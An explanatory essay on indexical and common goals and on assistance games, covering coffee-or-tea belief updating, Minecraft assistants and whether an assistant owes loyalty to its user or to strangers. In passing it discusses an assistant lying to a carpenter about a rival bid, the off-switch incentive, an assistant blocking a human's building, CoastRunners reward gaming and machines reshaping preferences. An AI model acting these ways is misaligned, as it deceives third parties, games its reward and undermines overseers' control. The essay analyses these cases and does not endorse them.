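# Whose preferences should an AI serve: individual, indexical and common goals

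## What makes a goal individual, indexical or common?

Developers generally intend an artificial intelligence (AI) system to act for its user, the company that pays for the service, or the public. The person or organisation the system acts for is its *principal*. To act for a principal, the system needs some account of what the principal wants. Wants differ in ways that matter when one agent adopts another's wants, or when many people's wants have to fit together. Philosophers drew many of the relevant distinctions in the 1970s and 1980s, with human beings in mind.

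An *outcome* is a way things could turn out. A *preference* is an agent's ranking of outcomes, whether or not the agent acts on it. For example, someone may prefer a dry Sunday but be unable to change the weather. A *goal* is an outcome, or a feature of outcomes, that an agent acts to bring about. Agents seek a *final goal* for its own sake and an *instrumental goal* because it helps them achieve another goal. Many goals are vague, such as "to live well". *Specification* means making a vague goal more definite by reasoning, without replacing it.

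A *utility function* gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. If Ana prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 express her ranking. So do 300, 20 and 1, since only the order matters as long as she knows what each choice will bring. When a choice could lead to different outcomes, the gaps between the numbers matter too, because she has to weight each number by the probability of its outcome. For a goal that an agent either attains or misses, the function can assign 1 to every outcome in which the agent attains it and 0 to the rest.

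An *individual goal* is a goal that one agent holds, whatever it is about. A hermit who works alone to save a wetland has an individual goal, even though the goal is not about the hermit. An *indexical goal* is a goal whose content depends on who holds it, or on when or where they hold it. For example, "that I be fed" is about Ana when Ana holds it and about Ben when Ben does. A *common goal* is a goal that all members of a group hold and that the same outcomes satisfy for each of them. An individual goal may or may not be indexical, and people can express a common goal in indexical words.

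### Perry's shopper

The term "indexical" comes from the philosophy of language. John Perry (1997), in *Indexicals and Demonstratives*, explains it with the word "I", which refers to whoever says it. What "you", "here" and "now" refer to also changes with the speaker, place and time.

An older example made indexicals a problem for the theory of action. In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, Perry (1979) recalled following a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him that he was making a mess. The trail grew thicker with every lap. When Perry finally realised that he himself was the shopper, he stopped and rearranged the sack in his own cart.

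John Perry had correctly believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess. He stopped when he came to believe "I am making a mess", but it is hard to say what that belief added. Replacing "I" with his name doesn't work, because the belief that John Perry is making a mess explains why he stopped only if he also believed "I am John Perry". A description fails for the same reason. Even if he believed that the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway west of the Mississippi was making a mess, he would still have to believe "I am that philosopher". Perry also imagined mirrors at the ends of the aisle. He could then point at his own reflection without recognizing himself, correctly believe "he is making a mess", and push the cart faster.

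Perry answered by separating the state a believer is in from what the believer believes. Well-meaning shoppers who are ready to say "I am making a mess" share a state that leads each of them to look in their own cart, but each has a belief about a different person. The same distinction applies to goals. Two hungry people who each want "that I be fed" are in similar states and will both reach for the bread, but the outcome that satisfies one may leave the other hungry.

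### Lewis and positions in a world

Perry's paper was about belief. David Lewis (1979) extended the point to desire in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, whose Latin terms distinguish attitudes to a statement from attitudes about oneself. On the usual view, people believe or want propositions. Lewis understood a proposition as a set of possible worlds, each of which is a complete way things could be. He proposed that the object of an attitude is instead a property that people ascribe to themselves or want to have. On his account, wanting a certain glue to dissolve in acetone is wanting to live in a world where it does. Wanting to be healthy is wanting a property that some inhabitants of a world have and others lack, so specifying the world does not settle whether a person's want is satisfied.

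Lewis supported this with the example of two gods who know exactly which world they inhabit, and so know every true proposition about it. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna; the other lives on the coldest and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which god he is, and this missing knowledge can't be of a proposition, because they already know every true one. Lewis then supposed that both gods want to inhabit exactly that world but don't much care which god they are. If one of them came to want to be the god on the tallest mountain, he would want something more than before, but not the truth of any further proposition.

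Lewis took a convenient notation for this from an example by the philosopher W. V. Quine. A cat chased by a dog wants to get onto a roof. Suppose a world contains two very similar cats, one safe on a roof and one in the dog's jaws. Whether the cat wants or fears that world depends on which of the two it is. The remedy is to pair each world with a position inside it. Philosophers call such a pair a centered world. Lewis observed that decision theory needs almost no change to assign probabilities and utilities to these pairs instead of to worlds.

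Let u(w) be the score of a world w, and u(w, i, t) its score from the position of person i at time t. A goal is non-indexical when the score does not depend on i or t.

Lewis described a decision that u(w) cannot represent. Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac, is lost in a library. He has worked out that he is either in the Stanford library, where the way out is down, or in the stacks of Widener, where it is up, and that each building contains a lost amnesiac. If both men go down, the one at Stanford gets out and the one in Widener does not, so Lingens has no single score to give that world. He can instead score it from each position, giving it 1 from the Stanford position and 0 from the Widener position. If p is the probability that he is the man at Stanford, going down is worth p to him and going up is worth 1 − p, so he should go down when p exceeds one half.

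The time t is there for a similar reason. Lewis, busy with graduate admissions, knew that on the following Wednesday evening he would sit by the fire and be glad that the chore was over. His world would be the same on Wednesday as on Monday, but he wanted to be at a later point in it.

Some philosophers doubt that action depends on indexical thought. *The Myth of the Essential Indexical* (1990) denies that agents in general have to take account of the relation between an indexical and the thing it refers to when they act. Cappelen and Dever went further in 2013 and tried to show that the whole topic is an illusion. *Some comments on Revisiting the Essential Indexical* calls Perry's reply to them "devastating". In *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (2022), Perry still maintains that there are, at least in the sense he originally meant. According to *Primitive Self-Ascription* (2015), Lewis's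 version has to treat self-ascription as a basic notion that cannot be analysed further, which leads to problems.

These disputes are mainly about what goes on in a mind when it acts, but a goal can meet the definition of indexical even if its holder has no concept of itself. Quine's cat may have no thought that corresponds to "I", but the outcome that satisfies it still differs from the one that satisfies the cat next door.

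### Alike in wording, or satisfied by the same outcomes?

Whether two agents would state their goals in the same words is a separate question from whether the same outcomes would satisfy both. Armstrong (2017) illustrates this in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, a paper largely about copies of a single agent, with the example of two nationalists who both believe in "my country right or wrong". If they live in different countries, they want different things and will be enemies if those countries go to war. Their goals no longer look alike once "my country" is replaced with the name of each country.

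Suppose that Ana and Ben are athletes competing for one prize, and each wants "that I win the prize". They have the same function, which gives 1 to a world where i, the person with the goal, wins and 0 to any other world. If Ana wins, the score is 1 from her position and 0 from Ben's, and if Ben wins, the scores are reversed. Now suppose that they play for the same team and each wants "that my team win". The wording is just as indexical, but "my team" refers to the same team for both of them, so their scores agree in every world.

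Agents can also agree about outcomes while they differ in words, which gives four combinations.

| | The same outcomes satisfy both | Different outcomes satisfy each |
|---|---|---|
| **Alike in wording** | Ana and Ben, teammates, each want "that my team win" | Ana and Ben, rivals, each want "that I win the prize" |
| **Different in wording** | Ana wants "that I win the prize"; her coach wants "that Ana win the prize" | Ana wants "that I win the prize"; Ben's mother wants "that my son win the prize" |

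Only the goals in the left-hand column are common, so similar wording is poor evidence of a common goal. The wording can also stay the same after two people stop sharing a goal. If Ben moves to a rival club, he can still want "that my team win", but he and Ana will now be opponents. Her coach's goal names Ana, so it would remain common after any such move.

Goals that are not common can still be compatible. If two hungry people each have the goal "that I be fed" and there are two loaves, one outcome can satisfy both goals. The goals are still separate, because each person's goal would be satisfied just as well if only that person ate.

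### Agent-relative and agent-neutral reasons

Moral philosophers draw a parallel distinction between reasons. Thomas Nagel drew it in 1970 using the terms "subjective" and "objective". Derek Parfit introduced the terms "agent-relative" and "agent-neutral", which Nagel then adopted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* illustrates Nagel's version with a telephone call to a friend. Suppose the caller's reason is that the call will make someone happy. The general principle is then that if an act will make someone happy, person p has reason to promote it. This reason is agent-neutral because the condition doesn't mention p, so making a stranger equally happy would be just as good a reason. If it matters that the happy person is the caller's friend, the condition becomes "if an act will make p's friend happy". That reason is agent-relative because the condition refers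 to p.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) applied the distinction first to whole moral theories. An agent-neutral theory gives everyone common aims, such as that there be less coercion, while an agent-relative theory gives different people different aims, such as each person's aim not to coerce others himself. On the agent-relative view, it would be wrong to coerce someone even if doing so would reduce total coercion. Korsgaard relates the contrast to two ideas of value. If each person has reason to promote her own happiness, then Ana's happiness is good for Ana and Ben's is good for Ben. If each person has reason to promote anyone's happiness, then happiness is good absolutely.

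The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds a weakness in classifying a particular reason by whether its statement contains "I" or "my", rather than by looking at a general principle. The fact that a beer now would make me happy may be the same fact as that a beer at 6:13 p.m. on a certain day would make a certain named person happy. If reasons are facts of this kind, anyone can restate them without pronouns, and no reason will turn out to be agent-relative. Utility functions raise the same difficulty. Ana's scores taken alone are just numbers assigned to worlds, with nothing indexical about them. To find out whether her goal is indexical, one has to ask what the scores would be if somebody else held it.

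Common goals are not always agent-neutral, because a group can share a goal that favors the group over everyone else. A whole team can share the goal "that my team win", but the goal is agent-relative in form because it refers back to the person who holds it. Reasons also differ from goals, since a person may have a reason to do something without wanting to do it.

Indexical goals need not be selfish, though the two are often confused. Parfit describes a mother, Clare, who can give her child some benefit or give a stranger a much greater one, and who chooses her child because she loves him. Her goal is indexical because it refers to "my child", but the benefit goes to him. Similarly, a parent might die for the goal "that my child be safe". Two parents of the same child share that goal, while parents of different children can come into conflict over it if both want the last bed in a hospital.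 A goal that doesn't refer to the person who holds it need not be kind, either. Someone who lives only to raise the value of a certain company's shares may care for nobody.

### How a goal comes to be common

One way to create a common goal is to design agents to have a single goal whose satisfaction does not depend on which of them holds it. For example, a firm might set two machines to keep the same warehouse at 18 degrees. Copying the words of a goal does not make it common if the words are indexical. A robot with an exact copy of its owner's wish "that I have coffee" would want coffee for itself. In a formal model called an *assistance game*, a person and a machine have a common goal from the start because they share one payoff, the person's, though only the person knows what it is.

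Another route is *aggregation*, a rule that turns the preferences of several people into one ranking or utility function. Friends who vote on a restaurant use such a rule. So does a planner who adds up utilities:

U(w) = u(w, Ana, t) + u(w, Ben, t)

Even if Ana and Ben each want only to eat, U gives each world a single score that is the same for both of them. The sum ranks worlds, but it becomes a common goal only if Ana and Ben, or agents who act for them, adopt it.

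People can also arrive at a common goal by coordination, without a designer or a rule for combining their preferences. Each person keeps their own final goal but finds that they can achieve it better if everyone aims at the same thing. For example, drivers who care only about their own journeys all have reason to want everyone to drive on the same side of the road. Game theorists call this a coordination game. The common goal is instrumental for each driver. Some theorists add *team reasoning*, in which people ask "what should we do?" and then each do their part.

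## How can a machine serve a goal that refers to someone else?

A machine that acts for a person often has to work out what that person wants from what they do. One method is *inverse reinforcement learning*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a *reward function*, which gives a number to each step an agent takes, and the agent learns behaviour that earns a high total. In inverse reinforcement learning, an algorithm infers a reward function that would explain someone's observed behaviour, on the assumption that the behaviour is at least roughly the best way to earn reward.

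A robot can infer a person's reward function and act on it without helping that person. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with coffee. People's behaviour in the morning often reveals a desire for coffee, but a robot that adopts this desire will want the coffee for itself.

Suppose Alice's function u(w, i, t) from the previous section gives a score of 1 to any world where i, the person with the goal, has coffee. A robot that substitutes itself for i will mistakenly try to get coffee for itself. To serve Alice, it has to keep her as i and act on u(w, Alice, t).

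Hadfield-Menell and colleagues thought this flaw was easy to fix by giving the robot one fixed objective, to maximise reward for the human. Whatever the robot learns about her then only makes it better at pursuing that objective. They saw a harder problem in the assumption that the person just does the task while the robot watches. Making coffee efficiently while someone watches in silence is a poor way to teach them to make it. The person might do better to explain the steps and point out where the spare coffee is, and the robot might ask what a button does.

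Stuart Russell, who co-wrote that paper, later put the approach into three principles, which he restates in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*:

1. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as far as possible.
2. The machine starts out uncertain about what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

On these principles, coffee matters to the machine only if somebody wants it. Russell contrasts this with employment, where an employer has to offer incentives because employees, unlike the machine, have interests of their own. The machine's uncertainty about what people want gives it a reason to watch, ask and accept correction, provided it can learn more. If it couldn't, it might as well pursue the average of the objectives it considers possible.

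### The assistance game

An assistance game expresses these ideas mathematically. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who called it a cooperative inverse reinforcement learning game, defined it by these parts:

- S is the set of states the world can be in, such as the positions of Alice, the robot and the cups.
- A^H and A^R are the actions open to the human and to the robot.
- T(s′ | s, a^H, a^R) is the probability that the next state is s′, given the present state s and the action each player takes.
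- Θ is the set of possible values of a parameter θ, which describes what the human wants. Only the human observes θ.
- R(s, a^H, a^R; θ) is the reward, which is the same for both players.
- P₀(s₀, θ) gives the probability of each combination of starting state and θ. Both players know these probabilities.
- γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Reward that comes t steps later counts for γ^t of its value, so with γ = 0.9 a reward of 1 two steps away is worth 0.81.

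At the start, chance picks a state and a value of θ according to P₀, and the human learns θ. At every step both players see the state, act, receive the same reward and see what the other did. Each follows a *policy*, a rule that picks an action on the basis of what the player has seen so far. The best pair of policies gives the highest expected value of

R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

where R₀, R₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps.

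The parameter θ describes the human's preferences, and the formula has no term for the robot's own preferences. It also has no bonus for teaching or learning, but the human still has a reason to teach and the robot to learn, because both get more reward when the robot knows θ.

Cooperative games in which the players have private information are usually very hard to solve, since each player may have to allow for everything the other could have seen. Here the only private information is θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this to reduce the game to a single-agent problem with |S| × |Θ| hidden states. With 100 states and 20 possible goals, there would be 2,000 hidden states. They also showed that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's *belief*, the probability it gives to each value of θ. The reduced problem can still be very difficult, but it is exponentially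 easier than the general one.

### Coffee or tea

Suppose that Alice wants either coffee or tea, and that the robot begins by giving each a probability of 0.5. The right drink is worth +1 to her, and so to the robot, and the wrong one −1. She walks to the coffee pot. The robot's model of Alice gives this a probability of 0.9 if she wants coffee and 0.2 if she wants tea. By Bayes's rule,

P(coffee | she walks to the pot) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) ≈ 0.82

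If the robot pours coffee now, it will be right with probability 0.82 and wrong with probability 0.18, so guessing is worth about 0.64. If it asks first and Alice answers truthfully, it will certainly bring the right drink, but the interruption subtracts 0.1. Asking is therefore worth 0.9, and the robot should ask.

Getting an answer raises the robot's expected reward from 0.64 to 1, so it should ask whenever asking lowers the reward by less than 0.36. With a penalty of 0.3, it would still ask. But if Alice had walked away from the pot, the probability of tea would have been about 0.89, and bringing tea would have had an expected reward of 0.78. Asking would have left only 0.7, so the robot should have made the tea without asking. Programmers don't have to write a rule about when to ask, because the shared reward already determines it.

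A small change to the example shows why such a robot might accept being stopped. Suppose the robot can't ask Alice what she wants, but she can halt it before it pours the wrong drink. If she does, she gets nothing and the score is 0. Starting to pour coffee is then worth 0.82. If the robot prevented her from halting it, the value would fall back to 0.64. Russell cites a general result that a robot uncertain about a person's preferences never has a positive incentive to stop that person from switching it off. A robot that was certain that Alice wanted coffee would see no benefit in letting her intervene.

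All of this depends on the robot's model of Alice. If the cups for both drinks are beside the pot, she will walk there whichever drink she wants, so the walk is no evidence of her preference. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes this dependence as a distinctive feature of assistance games: how the robot should revise its belief depends on the human's whole policy, including what she would have done if she had wanted something else. The starting probabilities matter too. If Alice wants cocoa but the robot initially gives it a probability of zero, Bayes's rule will never raise that probability, however often she pushes the cup away.

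### Why an expert is not the best teacher

Alice may have walked to the pot without thinking about the robot, but she could also choose her actions to teach it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that in some assistance games she should do so even if it means doing the current task less well. Their theorem concerns a robot that expects the human to act as an expert, always taking the action that brings her the most immediate reward. In some games, the human's best response to such a robot is to depart from that behavior.

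They proved it with a two-move game about office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. The human goes first and makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

An expert makes two staples whenever θ is below 0.5, however slightly, so the robot can tell only that θ is between 0 and 0.5. If it initially considered every value equally likely, it does best to act on the average, 0.25, and make 90 staples. Suppose θ is really 0.49. Ninety staples are then worth 45.9 to her, whereas 50 of each would be worth 50. If she makes one of each on her own turn, she loses 0.02, but the robot takes her to be almost indifferent and makes 50 of each, which gains her 4.1.

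Two staples followed by 90 more are worth 92(1 − θ), while one of each followed by 50 of each is worth 51 for any θ. She should therefore teach by making one of each when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. An expert does so only when θ is exactly 0.5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then compared the two kinds of demonstration. A simulated human steered a robot around a grid for the first half of the game. The robot then started from a random square and acted alone. Either 3 or 10 features of the map determined the reward, and the experiment covered 500 random settings of θ. In the case they illustrate, the expert went straight to the most rewarding area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map, while the teacher visited both rewarding areas. Overall, the robot lost less reward in the second half after teaching than after expert demonstration,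 and it had a better estimate of what the human wanted. The effect was large on all three measures (F > 962, p < .0001).

No real person took part in that experiment, and real people are less predictable teachers. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked what happens when the robot is wrong about whether a person is teaching. Suppose a robot thinks there is an even chance that it may walk on the grass, and then sees Alice take the pavement. If she is just walking, and picks grass or pavement at random when both are allowed, the chance that grass is allowed falls to one third. If she is teaching, she would have crossed the grass to show that it was allowed, so the chance falls to zero. A robot that mistakes her ordinary walk for a lesson will therefore be certain that the grass is forbidden, when there is still a one in three chance that it is allowed.

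Milli and Dragan proved that this mistake is never the safer one in a game with a shared payoff. Let H₀ be a person who acts literally, without teaching, and H₁ a person who teaches. R₀ and R₁ are robots that respond in the best way to H₀ and H₁ respectively, and U is the payoff of a pair. Then

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The outer two inequalities hold because each robot is the best partner for the person it expects. The middle one holds because a teacher is defined as someone who does at least as well with R₀ as a literal person does. So taking a teacher literally is at least as good as mistaking a literal person for a teacher.

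Milli and Dragan checked this against demonstrations from 60 people in an earlier experiment. Some participants earned points only for their own route across a grid of safe and dangerous tiles. Others also earned the points of a learner who would see their route. As the proof predicts, the robot built to expect teaching did worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. It also did slightly worse than the literal robot when people were trying to teach, although the difference was not statistically significant. Milli and Dragan suggest that people vary in how much they teach, and found some evidence for this. The best human policy may involve teaching, but building a robot that relies on it is risky.

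### From office supplies to Minecraft and conversation

Early assistance games typically had about ten possible goals on a small grid. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built one with more than 10^400 possible goals, set in a version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build things out of blocks. The human sees a plan of a house that the assistant can't see. Both get +1 for each correct change to a block and −1 for each incorrect one.

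A standard reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, failed at this. The first assistant trained with it built about 0% of the house when working with a simulated human, and after several adjustments it still built only 7%. Laidlaw and colleagues believe that PPO did poorly because it had to learn to predict the goal and to act on the prediction at the same time, from very noisy rewards. Their algorithm separates these two tasks. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each place and what the human will do next, and a search procedure adapted from the game-playing program AlphaZero uses these predictions to plan. The resulting assistant built 27% of the house and cut the simulated human's building actions from 200 to 158.

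Sixteen people then each built a house alone, with AssistanceZero, with an expert human helper, and with an assistant trained to imitate such a helper. For helpfulness, they rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5, the imitator 1.7 and the human expert 4.0. With AssistanceZero, they also needed significantly fewer actions than when they built alone. Some remarked on how it learned from corrections. After a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, it would remove others like them. This is good evidence that an assistant can pursue a hidden goal drawn from an enormous set, though the study was small and the goal was always a fixed plan of a house.

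At that stage Laidlaw and colleagues had only proposed using the method to train language models, the systems behind chatbots. Others have since applied assistance games to conversation by having existing language models guess what the user wants. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the fixed θ with a set of goals in plain words that can grow and shrink as people talk. Someone shopping for a cake might begin with "buy cake ingredients", narrow this to a vanilla cake for twelve, and then rule out dairy. A language model proposes candidate sets of goals, discards unlikely ones and ranks the rest. Ma and colleagues tested the method on shopping, household and coding tasks, but do not claim that it finds the best policy.

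Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, automated the choice between asking and acting that the robot faced with Alice's drink. Their assistant keeps a few weighted guesses about what the user wants, simulates the answers to a possible question, and asks only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking. They tested it on household cooking tasks in which a simulated user had unstated preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. When given examples of other users, it satisfied 56–59% of the preferences, compared with 44% for a model that other researchers had fine-tuned to ask questions, and it did so with about a fifth as many questions. It also satisfied about 6 percentage points more of the preferences than an assistant that always asked.

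In a separate test with ambiguous questions, the same method asked for clarification less often when users could correct a wrong answer afterwards, since a correction also reveals what they meant. Ordinary reasoning models did not adjust in this way, and tended to ask for less clarification when they had more time to reason. The results are encouraging for a method that needs no extra training, but more than 40% of the cooking preferences still went unmet. The method also looks only one question ahead, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues have not yet tested the assistant with real users.

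Better language models won't remove some other limits. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, studied a human and an assistant repeatedly playing the same kind of game. With just 10 possible preferences and 10 actions for each player, there are 10^20 pairs of policies to choose from. Their algorithms run efficiently and, over enough rounds, earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair would have earned. They proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share in every game unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. Particular games may well be easier. The guarantee also requires the human to follow one of the algorithms, which is a more practical difficulty.

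### Translating "I" and "my"

Laidlaw and colleagues tested whether an assistant can discover a player's hidden goal of building a particular house in Minecraft. This goal is not indexical, because the same blocks complete the house whoever wants it built. An assistant that copied the player's goal would therefore do no harm. The experiment did not test whether a machine can serve a goal that refers to someone else, such as getting that person coffee.

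One objection to assistance games is that nobody has a general theory for translating one agent's indexical goals into terms another agent can act on. When Alice is hungry, she has a goal about her own stomach. To serve it, Ben has to act quite differently than he would if he were hungry himself. In physics, the theory of relativity gives exact rules for converting positions and speeds between observers. An equivalent theory for goals would have to convert references to stomachs, homes and tastes. In an assistance game, this translation is already done by the time the designer writes the reward function R(s, a^H, a^R; θ).

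Translating the coffee goal is trivial, since replacing i with Alice is enough. Translation gets harder the more a goal depends on the other person's mind. Suppose Alice wants "a room that feels like home to me". Replacing "me" with "Alice" gives a correct sentence, but it doesn't tell a robot which arrangement of furniture would satisfy her. The robot needs a model of how rooms feel to her, and her feelings may depend on memories she couldn't describe. The robot's own categories for rooms may not capture the difference she cares about.

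Language models arguably already handle "I" and "my" well. If a user types "remind me to call my sister", an assistant will normally take "me" and "my" to refer to the user and set the reminder. It does this without having been given a theory of indexicals, and people don't need one either. Where a goal depends on taste, the assistant can show Alice two arrangements and ask which she prefers.

The reply is convincing about understanding, at least for everyday requests, but understanding what a goal refers to is different from having the goal. A fraudster who hears a customer say "I want my savings to be safe" knows whose savings she means, and needs to know it to steal them. A machine could likewise interpret every pronoun correctly while pursuing something else. An assistance game rules this out by definition, because the robot's payoff is the human's. A developer training a real system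 has no such guarantee and has to get the system to share the human's goal through training.

Laidlaw and colleagues give an example of how easily training can miss the intended goal. In one of their attempts to make PPO work, they rewarded the assistant only for the correct blocks it placed itself, instead of for everything it and the human built. They warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant may have an incentive to stop the human from building so that it can place the blocks itself. The change in reward shifted the goal from "that the house be built" to something closer to "that I build the house". An assistant might understand the human's plan equally well under either reward.

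The objection is therefore weaker against an assistant that handles small requests and can check with the user than against a machine that acts for a long time on its own. Frequent corrections from the user can take the place of a theory, whereas a machine acting alone could take many actions based on a slightly wrong translation before anyone noticed.

### Whose goal, and at what time?

Even a perfect translation must start from the right person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define their game for a single human whose θ never changes, but a machine in a shared kitchen may hear several voices. Suppose Alice always drinks coffee, Ben always drinks tea, and someone says "order my usual". If the machine assigns a 0.7 probability to the voice being Alice's, coffee has a 0.7 chance of being right, and with the same rewards as before, guessing is worth 0.4 and asking 0.9. A machine that treated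 the account as one person would see a customer who orders coffee half the time and tea the other half, and even after years of observation its guesses would be right only half the time.

Knowing who is speaking doesn't always settle whose goals count. Suppose the account belongs to Alice, and Ben tells the machine to "delete Alice's photos". It's clear whose photos he means, but the machine still has to determine whether Ben has the authority to give that order. It can't determine this by inferring preferences from behaviour alone, because it first needs to establish whose behaviour is evidence of the preferences it should serve. The developer, the account holder or the law has to specify who the principal is. If Alice and Ben are both principals and they disagree, the machine also needs a way to combine their preferences.

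The goal must also specify the time t. Suppose Alice asks in the evening for an alarm at six the next morning, but at six she would rather sleep. If the machine serves the preference she has at that moment, it will let her sleep, and she will probably be angry by nine. Her earlier preference should normally win here, since people set alarms to wake them even if they would rather stay asleep. But if she orders coffee at eight and no longer wants it at half past because she feels sick, her later preference should win. Neither always following the latest preference nor always following the original request would serve her in both cases.

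Newer versions of the assistance game let preferences change. In the model of Ma and colleagues, goals can change during a conversation. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues allow a new θ in every round, but their guarantees require the whole sequence of preferences to be fixed before play begins. They prove that learning is fundamentally limited if preferences can respond to earlier rounds, as they would if Alice came to like whatever the machine kept bringing her. Letting θ change also leaves open which preference to serve when an earlier one conflicts with a later one. Russell lists this as an unsolved problem, along with the danger that machines will change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy.

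## Should a machine favour its user over other people?

Much of what a machine does for its user also affects other people. Suppose Alice's assistant is ordering shelves from Omar, a carpenter, who has offered to deliver them next Friday. Getting them this Friday instead would be worth £10 to Alice. It would cost Omar £30 to pay a helper, though he would still make a profit on the job. In one version, the assistant asks for this Friday, and Omar agrees because he wants to keep a good customer. In the other, Omar says no, the assistant invents a rival carpenter who can deliver this week, and Omar gives in. In both versions, Alice gains £10 and Omar loses £30.

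Whether the assistant should do either of these things depends on what it means to serve Alice, and on how much Omar counts.

### What serving a user could mean

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six targets that developers could align a machine with. These targets can lead to quite different behaviour, even when the machine has only one user.

| Target | What the assistant goes by | What it might do about the shelves |
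|---|---|---|
| **Instructions** | What Alice tells it to do | She typed "this Friday, whatever it takes", so it lies to Omar |
| **Expressed intentions** | What she means by it | "Whatever it takes" was a figure of speech, so it bargains without lying |
| **Revealed preferences** | What her behaviour shows that she prefers | She usually pays extra for speed, so it offers Omar more money |
| **Informed preferences** | What she would want if she were rational and informed | She has forgotten that the wall will still be wet, so it accepts next Friday |
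| **Interests** | What is objectively best for her | She can't afford the shelves, so it urges her to wait |
| **Values** | What it morally ought to do, as she or society defines this | It also considers what Friday would cost Omar |

Few researchers want a machine that follows instructions to the letter. Gabriel recalls King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got exactly that. In the computer game CoastRunners, an agent that had learned to maximise its score kept circling, scoring well without finishing the race.

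A machine that follows Alice's intentions avoids this kind of mistake, but it needs to know a great deal about language, culture and institutions to work out what she means. If it acts much faster than people do, it will also face choices that nobody has thought about yet, where there is no intention to follow. And Alice may intend something foolish or cruel. If she deliberately tells the assistant to invent a rival carpenter, understanding her intention doesn't protect Omar.

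Revealed preferences let a machine act without waiting for orders, and the robot in an assistance game tries to infer them. Gabriel objects that in practice many different reward functions fit the same behaviour. Alice may regularly pay for fast delivery because she loves speed or because she always orders too late. Her past choices also give little evidence of what she would want in an emergency she has never faced.

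Gabriel's deeper objection is that it isn't clear why people's choices should have this authority. Addicts choose things that harm them, and some people want to see others fail. He also cites the economist Amartya Sen's point that people who have had little opportunity or hope may come to accept having little. A machine that served only revealed preferences would therefore help those people least.

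Correcting for ignorance and bad reasoning removes some of these errors but not the malice. As David Hume argued, someone can be fully informed, reason perfectly and still want to hurt another person. Some philosophers reply that rationality also rules out worthless ends, such as devoting one's life to counting blades of grass, but they disagree about which ends are worthless.

People disagree less about what makes a life go well, and most lists include health, security, shelter, education, autonomy and friendship. A machine that served Alice's interests would not help her to harm herself, but it may overrule her. Her interests can also conflict with Omar's, since stealing from him might be good for her. Gabriel therefore prefers principles that can leave Alice free to direct the machine within moral limits. One example is John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which lets people act as they wish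 unless they harm someone else. Gabriel thinks it is difficult to choose the principles and to decide who has the right to choose them. He thinks the task is to find principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair, rather than to discover the one true moral theory.

If Alice is a machine's only user, a machine aligned with any target except values will take Omar into account only if she cares about him. Its developer could make it understand Alice perfectly and still not know what it owes Omar.

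### The loyal machine and the impartial machine

Stuart Russell's first principle is that a machine should realise human preferences, but it does not specify whose. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he considers both a machine loyal only to its owner and one that gives everyone's preferences equal weight.

People already rely on loyal agents. A lawyer, for example, argues for the client and leaves the other side's case to its own lawyer. Alice can safely tell her AI assistant the highest price she would pay only if it won't use this to help Omar. She can also correct it when it misjudges what she wants, whereas a stranger it misjudged might never find out. And if it serves only her, it is clear who should answer for what it does.

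A loyal assistant will get Alice the £10 even if it has to lie, unless she objects. That looks less attractive once everybody has such an assistant. Suppose that people are suppliers as often as they are customers. For every £10 that someone's own assistant gains her, another person's assistant costs her £30, so on average she is £20 worse off. She still has no reason to be the only one to give up her assistant, because she would lose the £10 gain and still suffer the £30 loss. The law can punish fraud, but Omar may never find out that the rival carpenter didn't exist. A capable machine could also find ways to hurt him that no law yet forbids.

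The case for impartiality is that £30 matters as much to Omar as it would to Alice, even though she paid for the machine. If the pounds measure how much each of them cares, an impartial assistant will leave the delivery date alone in both versions, because Omar's £30 outweighs Alice's £10. But if Alice is poor and Omar is rich, her £10 may matter more than his £30. The assistant would then press for delivery this Friday, and it might lie to get it if it considered only gains and losses.

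The best-known problem Russell raises for an impartial machine is that it may leave its owner to help a stranger. If a household robot could do more good by helping a hungry person abroad than by making dinner for its owner, Alice, it would have reason to leave. Few people would buy such a robot. A defender of impartiality could reply that the robot should consider long-term effects, since machines do little good unless people can depend on them. The robot would then probably stay and make dinner, but Alice would still have to trust that its calculation will favour her every evening.

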